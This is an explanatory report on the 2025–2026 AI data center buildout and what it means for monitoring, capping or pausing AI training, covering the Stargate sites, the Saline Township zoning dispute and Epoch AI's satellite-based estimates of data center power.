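# The AI data center buildout of 2025 and 2026 and its effect on plans to monitor, cap or pause AI training

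## What was built, and what compute governance plans assumed

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the specialized chips it needs and the data centers that house them. Researchers developed the idea when the largest AI clusters drew a few dozen megawatts of electricity. In 2025 and 2026, technology companies built much larger ones, the biggest of them above a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, equates a gigawatt with the demand of about a million US homes.

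Proposals to monitor, cap or pause the training of AI models depend on training happening in a few places that outsiders can find. The buildout made those places bigger and easier to spot, but it also gave many companies, investors and governments a stake in keeping them in use. It is unclear which effect matters more, and the answer may well depend on the kind of restriction.

### How chips become a training run

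The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT acquire their abilities in training, a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) to fit a vast body of data. Using the finished model to answer users is called inference. Both use AI compute, the processing capacity of specialized chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulatory proposals set limits in both units, for instance 10^25 FLOP for a training run or 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster.

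Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, whether or not they own the chips. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a recent frontier training run used about 10^26 FLOP. Developers train at this scale because a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as they add compute, data and weights, an empirical regularity known as scaling laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months, while the price-performance of GPUs had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Compute therefore grew about fourfold per year and price-performance about 1.3 to 1.4-fold, so spending on compute per model must have roughly tripled each year.

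The size of a run follows from four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Nvidia's H100 has a theoretical speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 8-bit number format common in frontier training. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a site's total speed by the H100's to get the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

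Sixteen H100s at 50 percent utilization perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and reach 10^22 FLOP in a week. They would need 200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would need about four months, and a hundred thousand about twelve days.

Developers use far more chips than this minimum, hundreds of thousands according to Ostrovsky. One reason is that they go through many experiments and dead ends before the final training run. Ostrovsky cites Epoch AI estimates that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

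Training is also more efficient when the chips are in one place, because they constantly exchange intermediate results and distance makes the exchange slower and more expensive. Multi-site training, in which a network links chips in several data centers to train one model, gives up some of that efficiency for access to more power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a cluster as an interconnected set of AI servers, a data center as the facility that hosts clusters, and a workload as a program that runs on them. A training run is a workload, so a satellite can photograph the data center but not the run itself.

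A site's electricity use can be estimated from its number of chips. Epoch AI multiplies the chip count by the server power per chip and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which gives the site's IT power. To include cooling and electrical losses, it multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, which gives facility power. Sastry and colleagues mention a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division had announced. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's servers alone draw 25.5 megawatts. With Epoch AI's factors, that becomes 29 megawatts of IT power and 35 megawatts of facility power. The difference matters more around a thousand megawatts, where a site can be "gigawatt-scale" in facility power but not in IT power.

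### The buildout

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle led the spending. These companies are called hyperscalers because they own the most cloud and data center capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4 percent of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Frontier developers often rent capacity from these companies. Anthropic uses an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, runs on chips that Oracle owns.

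By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts for the entire facilities. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The largest data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has a capacity of 1.475 million H100-equivalents. In August 2024, the largest had 80,000, by Epoch AI's count. Builders now go from empty land to a working site in under two years. Connecting to the public grid (interconnection) has become a bottleneck, and Ostrovsky describes companies getting around it by generating power on site, mostly from natural gas.

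### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and talent) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) restated these four properties for a wider audience a month later. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats them and adds that frontier AI cannot do without compute.

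Detectability means that large-scale AI work leaves physical traces. In 2024 an AI supercomputer had tens of thousands of chips and used up to dozens of megawatts. Its building was the size of several football fields and required permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Their main reservations are that an owner might hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing.

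The buildout makes the largest data centers easier to detect, but how much it helps with smaller ones is less clear. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might miss smaller ones. By the arithmetic above, 10,000 H100s are about enough to complete 10^26 FLOP in four months. A determined violator could therefore attempt a run of recent frontier size without a gigawatt site, at a facility near the lower limit of what satellites detect. This would be slow and inflexible, with little room for the experiments that normally come first.

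Excludability is the ability to keep someone from using a resource. A chip can serve only one user at a time, and whoever holds it can cut its power or network connection. Published data and algorithms lack this property because copies cost almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable, so a regulator can write a limit as a number. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Power is a rougher measure, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. For example, Amazon's New Carlisle site has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000). Rules set in megawatts and in FLOP/s would therefore rank the two sites in opposite order.

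The supply chain is concentrated because very few companies can make the chips or the tools for making them. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market in data center GPU design. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the manufacturing bottlenecks were still in place in 2026, and that high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is another bottleneck because only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. The enormous growth in demand does not seem to have reduced this concentration much.

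Some long-run trends weaken the case. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability, cheaper chips reduce the cost of those FLOP, and progress in multi-site training would let developers spread a run over smaller facilities. Sastry and colleagues reply that as long as scaling keeps improving models, the most capable ones will still come from the few actors with the most compute. That reply supports a rule that applies to whichever developers are ahead, but it supports a fixed limit less well, because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Lowering the limit to compensate brings ever smaller sites within its scope, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden facilities is then the first part of enforcement to fail.

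### Caps, pauses and moratoriums

Three kinds of restriction recur in the debate, and they need different information about a site.

A training cap forbids any training run from using more than a set number of FLOP, but allows smaller runs and inference. To enforce it, inspectors must know how much compute each run has used. Outside observation gives only an upper bound, which assumes that all the chips ran at full speed for the whole period. A site that spent three months on one enormous run looks the same from above as one that spent them answering users. A cap therefore requires workload verification, which means checking what the chips are used for. Heim and colleagues note that internet traffic can help distinguish training from inference, because inference clusters have constant traffic while training clusters typically read data stored on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements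 About AI Development* (2025) describes a finer test, in which an operator shows that its chip activity matches an approved signature, such as inference with a particular model on 128 H100s. Inspectors would not have to see users' data. Earlier attempts to classify workloads give some grounds for optimism, but it is still unclear how finely such a test must distinguish between workloads. If a run is spread across several sites, inspectors would also have to add up the compute used at each one.

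A training pause is a halt to some or all frontier runs, for a period or until certain conditions hold. If it covers all of a developer's frontier training, verifiers only need to confirm that no such run is under way, without measuring FLOP. But they have to check everywhere the developer could train, and one developer may rent chips in many buildings from several owners. Epoch AI says these rental arrangements are often secret. A company can also pause on its own, but outsiders then mostly have to take its word.

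A construction moratorium halts new data centers, usually above a set power demand, and leaves existing ones running. It requires the least information to enforce. Regulators need to know where a planned site is, how much power it will draw and whether work has begun. Permits, interconnection requests and satellite images supply most of this, and nobody has to inspect chips. But a moratorium limits training only loosely, because existing data centers could still be used for very large runs. At 50 percent utilization, Colossus 2 alone could in principle perform more than 10^28 FLOP in a hundred days, over a hundred times the compute of a recent frontier run.

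The main published plans deal with caps and pauses:

- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a training cap under a coalition led by the United States and China, with inspectors at the chips.
- Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop runs above a threshold through limits in the hardware, tracking of chips and buyers, and controls on exports and production.
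- *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example with limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference, and begins with a US government request that companies stop any new run that might exceed the training limit.
- The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter scheme, in which developers give notice of large runs and compute providers check the notice before granting access.

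Moratoriums on data center construction come from state and federal politics. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the policies in eight proposals for international agreements, and none of their categories is a halt to data center construction. The closest is a cap on chip production, which two of the eight proposals include.

### Easier to control, or less likely to be tried

One hypothesis is that the buildout made control easier. A gigawatt site needs cooling equipment, substations and a power supply that are very hard to conceal, and an authority could stop it by cutting the electricity at a single point. MIRI's draft treaty calls for gathering chips into monitored facilities, and companies have already done part of that gathering for commercial reasons. Epoch AI, which works mostly from public sources, estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range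 of 30 to 79 percent. A government with inspectors and subpoenas should be able to find more. The hypothesis is weakest for the compute that is still unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

The opposing hypothesis is that the buildout made governments less likely to try a cap or pause. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs $38 billion in capital per gigawatt of IT power, and its owners and lenders expect a return. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that large concentrations of compute are an economic and political resource, and that companies might try to capture their regulators. Governments also have their own reasons to hold back, since major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

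A government that looked only at future costs and benefits would disregard sunk investment, which is money already spent that nobody can recover. A restriction threatens future income. A training cap would leave the chips free for inference, so the loss depends on how much of a site's value comes from training ever larger models. A construction moratorium would mainly affect planned spending, which is not sunk.

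Large data centers also attract opposition. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels rose in Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed gas turbines at its first Colossus site. Wholesale electricity prices rose 76 percent in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centers, though some industry observers blame flawed forecasts instead. The same spending that could make politicians less willing to stop training could therefore also make them more willing to stop construction.

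Both hypotheses can be true, because a restriction can become more feasible while people become less willing to attempt it. The chance that a restriction takes effect is roughly the chance that someone attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. If, to use invented numbers, the buildout cut the chance of an attempt from 10 to 5 percent and raised the chance of it working from 40 to 80 percent, the overall chance would stay at 4 percent.

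The technical literature is mostly about whether an attempt to monitor, cap or pause AI training would work. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions from their analysis. Scher and colleagues call verification practical but say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume such political will either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers its reporting scheme technologically feasible and sets the political challenges aside.

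Political will and verification affect each other. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable verification to raise political will, because permitted work could then continue at facilities that would otherwise have to shut down. Opposition from owners can also hinder verification, since those with tens of billions of dollars in a site have reason to keep inspectors out, and workloads are much harder to verify without inspectors.

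## Stargate: one developer, seven US sites and several owners

Stargate is a program to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI will use the computing capacity, but other companies own the chips, and in most cases still other companies construct the buildings. A government that wanted to find out or limit what OpenAI trains there would have to choose which of these companies to deal with, and they know very different things about the training.

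### From announcement to construction

President Trump presented Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. According to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would start deploying $100 billion immediately. The first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. Data Center Dynamics reported that SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

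The $500 billion was a goal, and later totals were also mostly plans. In September 2025 the partners named five more sites and gave a figure of over $400 billion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* described that sum as already put towards the project, while Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) described it as investment over the following three years.

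It is hard to establish how much money investors and lenders have provided, partly because much of it seems to bypass the joint company. OpenAI and Oracle were apparently building 4.5 gigawatts of data centers without SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, although OpenAI calls these Stargate sites too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the capital cost of the one completed site at $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of the announced sum. More has been spent on construction elsewhere, but far less than that sum.

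Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites in April 2026, with a combined planned facility power of over 9 gigawatts. The table lists chip owners as announced in 2025.

| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Developer | Chip owner | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Crusoe | Oracle | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Vantage | Oracle | On-site gas |
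| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | Mostly on-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Vantage | Oracle | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Related Digital | Oracle | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Probably grid |

Only Abilene was running in April. Epoch AI projected that five of the other sites would be completed in late 2028 and gave no date for Lordstown, which is mainly a server factory. If Abilene is now complete, about an eighth of the planned capacity is in operation.

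In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to about 2 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gives several reasons: financing negotiations had failed, winter weather had knocked out liquid cooling for days, and power for the extra buildings was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped look for another tenant for the expansion site, reportedly to keep a competitor's chips out. Microsoft eventually took 900 megawatts next door. A limit that applied only to OpenAI could similarly result in the same chips going to a different developer.

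In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for an eighth campus, in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) puts its capacity at about 8 gigawatts of IT power, about as much as the seven earlier sites combined. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that SB Energy will own and operate the campus and plans a $33 billion power plant for it. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028, and construction should last until 2032. Nearly all of this spending has been promised but not yet made.

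OpenAI may also scale back on its own. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was discussing lower expectations for 2027 because candidates who favor restrictions had won in the November elections. Radar Digital is a small outlet, so this report deserves some caution.

### Abilene, building by building

Crews began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, eight months before Stargate was announced at the White House. Lancium runs the campus, and Crusoe develops the buildings. Oracle leases the buildings from Crusoe and fills them with its own Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity from Oracle. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, among the partners.

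Epoch AI has reconstructed when each building came into use, mostly from satellite images, filings and company statements:

| Date | Buildings in use | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127,000 | Crusoe announcement, satellite image |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255,000 | State filing, satellite images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509,000 | Estimate based on an Oracle statement in April |
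| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764,000 | Oracle earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 | Estimate based on the pace of construction |

In April, Epoch AI believed that four buildings, which looked finished from above, were running with 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Then Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, and Epoch AI halved its figure. A government that required Oracle to report each activation would have had the right number from the start.

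The campus gets electricity from the grid and from gas turbines on the site. A 200-megawatt substation already existed, and a second, one-gigawatt substation looked complete in July 2026. At full size the whole campus draws about 1.2 gigawatts, but its IT equipment draws less than one gigawatt.

### Why several sites generate their own power

At least three of the seven sites use on-site gas plants, chiefly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The market-data firm Cleanview reported in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that the wait in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's largest utility had stopped taking connection requests.

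The large turbines that utilities normally use also had waiting times of up to seven years, so Crusoe bought 29 smaller ones derived from jet engines. Texas approved Crusoe's permit for a 360-megawatt plant within six days. Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines with a combined capacity of 2.58 gigawatts for the Shackelford County site, and the New Mexico developers chose 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. Cleanview estimates that Stargate's developers are building a total of 6.8 gigawatts of generating capacity for their own use.

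It is unclear how much time the gas plant has saved. Crusoe finished its first two buildings about a year after vertical construction began, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. But Epoch AI judged the existing substation sufficient for both, so the gas plant may have contributed little to that speed. The third and fourth buildings missed their planned date of March 2026, and Cleanview reports that they were still offline in June, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate of a late May start. Amazon's grid-connected site at New Carlisle, begun around the same time, passed a gigawatt in March.

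Cleanview puts the usual cost of a data center without its chips at $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt, while Crusoe's chief executive put his company's cost at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a data center on the grid pays for power plants through its electricity bills.

On-site power also depends on permits and fuel. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that was to supply the Doña Ana County site. Environmental groups have asked federal regulators for a longer comment period, which Cleanview thinks could delay the project by years. Avoiding the grid queue therefore exposes a developer to other agencies that could stop the project, though for reasons unrelated to AI training.

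### The dispute in Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In September 2025 its board refused to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a Stargate data center. The landowners and the developer, Related Digital, sued days later and settled in October, according to WXYZ's *Court hearing set over woman's effort to intervene*.

The developer argued that Michigan bans exclusionary zoning, which means a local government may not completely exclude a lawful and economically viable land use for which there is a demonstrated need. The township settled before any court ruled on whether it had done so. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) reports that under the settlement the township had to let the project go ahead, and Related Digital promised to invest $10 million locally, protect water resources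 and set up a fund for decommissioning the site.

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the street, tried to reopen the case. Her attorney said the town had voted no at every step "and then the lawyers folded on them" (Meerschaert, 2026, *Neighbor seeks to overturn Saline Township data center deal*). The township's attorney replied that he and his colleagues had only explained the legal possibilities and that the trustees had made the decision.

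Haushalter also claimed that the board had approved the settlement in secret. In February 2026 a judge rejected her request to join the case because the board had taken public comments before its vote and she had missed a 30-day deadline (Meerschaert, 2026, *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected*).

By then construction had been going on for weeks. State regulators had approved the power contract with the utility DTE in December, and Michigan's attorney general questioned why parts of such contracts were blacked out, according to WXYZ's *Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene* (2026). The developer held a formal groundbreaking in June.

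In July the township approved a tax break, as the settlement required. Oracle had asked for a 50 percent reduction over 12 years on a project it valued at $43 billion, but the township used the settlement's figure of $4.8 billion, which made the tax break much smaller. In August a resident and her attorney appealed to the State Tax Commission, arguing that the township had skipped crucial steps, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

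The township's refusal was in effect a construction ban for one site, and it lasted about a month. The township, a small local government, had to weigh the cost of a lawsuit against a developer with far more money. Lordstown has banned future data centers, but the ban does not stop the Stargate project there. None of these disputes was about what OpenAI would train.

### Who could report on training, and who could limit it

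Enforcing a cap or pause depends on who can tell what the chips are doing. The table shows what each party can know, using Abilene as an example. This is inferred from each party's role, and private contracts may give a party more or less access.

| Party | What it can know about training | What a government could require |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Which models it trains, on which chips, for how long and with how many FLOP | Notice of large runs, a cap, a pause |
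| Oracle | How many chips OpenAI rents, when they are active and perhaps how busy they are | Records of chip use, checks on large runs, suspension of access |
| Crusoe | Power and cooling demand in each building | Load records, a power limit |
| Lancium | At most the electricity use of the campus | Load records |
| Utility and gas supplier | How much electricity or fuel each delivers | Delivery records, a cutoff |
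| Nvidia | How many chips it sold and to whom | Sales records, limits on future deliveries |
| Investors and lenders | Costs, construction progress and rent | Financial disclosure |

Only OpenAI can be relied on to know the size of a training run. It also has the most to lose from a cap, so a regulator would want a second source, and Oracle is the obvious candidate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme also relies on the compute provider to check the size of a run. This works well when a customer rents chips for a particular run. At Abilene, however, Oracle has handed over entire buildings, so OpenAI can start a new run without asking for more chips.

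Rental records would therefore be of little use for checking a cap on training. At 50 percent utilization, a single building with 127,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine days, and the full campus could do it in a little over a day. OpenAI would pay the same rent for that time whether it trained a model or answered users. To check compliance, Oracle would need to record which chips worked together and for how long, and might need some access to the workload.

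Power data also don't distinguish training from inference, and the first two buildings ran both, according to Tom's Hardware. The utility has even less information than Crusoe, because some of the electricity doesn't pass through its meters. Cutting the power would be a poor way to enforce a training pause, since it would also interrupt services for users. At Abilene, the authorities would have to stop the gas turbines as well as the grid supply.

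A duty on Oracle would still be useful, because Oracle owns the chips at five of the seven sites, which have about 85 percent of the planned capacity. Adding SoftBank would cover all seven, whereas a duty on the sites' developers would have to reach at least six companies. But OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, so it could move a training run to chips that neither Oracle nor SoftBank owns. Only a duty on OpenAI itself would apply wherever the run took place.

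In November 2026, OpenAI pledged to publish construction plans and noise projections before building, issue annual updates during construction and stop using broad nondisclosure agreements with local officials, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. The company also asked lawmakers to limit such agreements for all developers. For the Ohio campus, OpenAI (2026) promises yearly reports on hiring, investment, water and energy use. These disclosures would help a regulator enforce a construction moratorium, but they do not cover training runs.

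### Federal backing

Only the federal government could easily place the same duty on OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at every site, and it has promoted the project from the beginning. At the announcement, Trump promised executive orders to secure enough energy, according to Fortune (2025), and the partners described Stargate as a way to protect national security.

The federal government is more involved in Ohio. Part of the campus is on a former uranium-enrichment site that the Department of Energy owns, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports that the commerce and energy secretaries were deeply involved. As a landowner, the government could try to make inspections or reports on large training runs a condition of using the site, and monitoring equipment would be easier to install before the first buildings open in 2028. But officials who helped arrange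 the project have little reason to add conditions that might deter its lenders.

The financing also gives Nvidia, SB Energy and SB Energy's lenders a stake in the site. If OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy could not find another tenant, SB Energy would try to sell the site, and Nvidia would cover up to $105 billion of the loss in value once the initial phase was complete. A training cap that made large data centers less valuable could therefore cost Nvidia money, in addition to reducing its chip sales. The guarantee excludes unfinished buildings, so SB Energy and its lenders would be the first to lose money from a construction moratorium.

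Local governments may acquire a similar stake. Under a proposed term sheet attributed to Pike County (2026), the county, its schools and other local bodies would receive $1.5 billion if all 17 planned buildings are completed. In exchange, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. Most of the money would come from annual payments for each operating building, so the local bodies would lose income if construction stopped early. A training cap that left the buildings in operation would not directly reduce those payments.

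A reporting duty seems the easiest of these measures to combine with federal support. It would leave the chips in use and cost the companies little compared with what they spend on the sites. A cap or pause would require the government to restrict the work it helped OpenAI get land and power for.

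## Epoch AI's satellite tracker: what outsiders can see

Crusoe can look up how much power each building at Abilene uses, but outsiders have to estimate it. The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub, a free database that opened in November 2025. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that insiders have a lot of proprietary data that many other people lack. The hub also serves as a test of how well researchers without legal powers can detect data centers.

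### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, company announcements, other databases or social media, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked over Madison County on Google Earth and noticed a large area of cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, they also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site by accident.

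From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of features:

- cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- a row of backup generators, usually diesel
- an electrical substation nearby

Land area is a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI measured 3.5 square kilometers for the Abilene campus and 11 for Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana, but only 0.39 for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has 276,000 H100-equivalents.

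Most searches begin with a tip, so the hub is weak evidence about whether satellites would find a data center that nobody had mentioned. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts refers to finding these unmentioned data centers, which is harder. A government that tried would have to search whole countries systematically and inspect whatever looked suspicious.

### Estimating its power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates roughly how much electricity a building can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The site's power then follows from a count of the units:

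IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is a correction for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a check on the model. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one ton of cooling, and a cooling-tower ton is 4,396 watts. That works out to 211.7 megawatts, less than 1 percent above the estimate.

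Most comparisons are less exact. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, such as a chip count, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of it. This range probably understates the model's error a little, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data. Based on product specifications, errors could reach a factor of two in either direction, since the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 megawatts, that means a range of about 360 to 700 megawatts.

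Researchers can make larger errors when they misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each house tens of thousands of chips, but they have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not apply to them.

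Permits help with some of these cases. A company that installs diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often buy enough backup power for the whole site, but at the largest AI data centers they increasingly buy less, so an estimate of the site's power based on its generators may be too low. Permits also describe plans, which companies change.

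It therefore helps to have several sources. Epoch AI had six for Abilene, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and settled on 147. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends using images as an independent check on permits and company statements, and as one of several verification methods for future AI agreements. Its author contributed to the hub.

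All these figures are capacities. Actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

### From power to computing capacity

Chips are indoors, so satellite images don't show their number or type. Some companies publish this information, and Epoch AI considers power estimates based on a chip count more reliable than those based on cooling. In most cases, it has to infer the chip type from the owner's purchases, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For instance, a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 presumably has Nvidia B200s. Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment.

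Misidentifying the chips can cause a larger error in estimated computing capacity than misjudging the power. At the server power given earlier, 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s. It can run about 46,000 of the newer Nvidia GB200 processors used at Colossus 2, which have the capacity of 116,000 H100s. With the Huawei chips used at Horinger in China, it would provide the capacity of about 48,000 H100s.

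Newer chips also provide more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that capacity per megawatt at the record sites grew by about 40 percent per year. A limit set in megawatts would therefore allow more compute each year unless regulators kept lowering it.

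### Colossus 2 in numbers

Colossus 2 in Memphis is a good site for following these steps because its owner disclosed the chips. The table combines the site history in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (August 2026) with a later estimate from the hub.

| Date | State of the site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers installed, gas turbines not fully connected | 0 | 0 |
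| October 19, 2025 | First group of chips running | 239 | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | Second group running | 490 | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Expansion running, third building half roofed | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Updated estimate | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| February 25, 2027 | Third building complete (projection) | 1,531 | 1,824,000 |

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the 121 chillers could support about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each. SpaceX later gave the real numbers in its S-1, the filing a company makes with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The first group had about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Adding 14 percent for other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power. Each processor has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the group amounts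 to 278,000 H100-equivalents.

The second group had 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 megawatts of server power. Adding the same 14 percent brought the group to 251 megawatts and the total to 490 megawatts.

For the next phase, the filing mentioned at least 220,000 more processors and over 400 additional megawatts, which brought server power to about 830 megawatts and IT power to 946. But the filing described this phase as an expansion, so Epoch AI still had to check whether SpaceXAI had completed it. The cooling equipment visible in June was enough for about 850 megawatts of IT power, only 10 percent below 946, and the power supply was enough for about 900. This made Epoch AI confident that the expansion was running. In this case the company supplied the more precise number, and Epoch AI used the images to check that the equipment was there.

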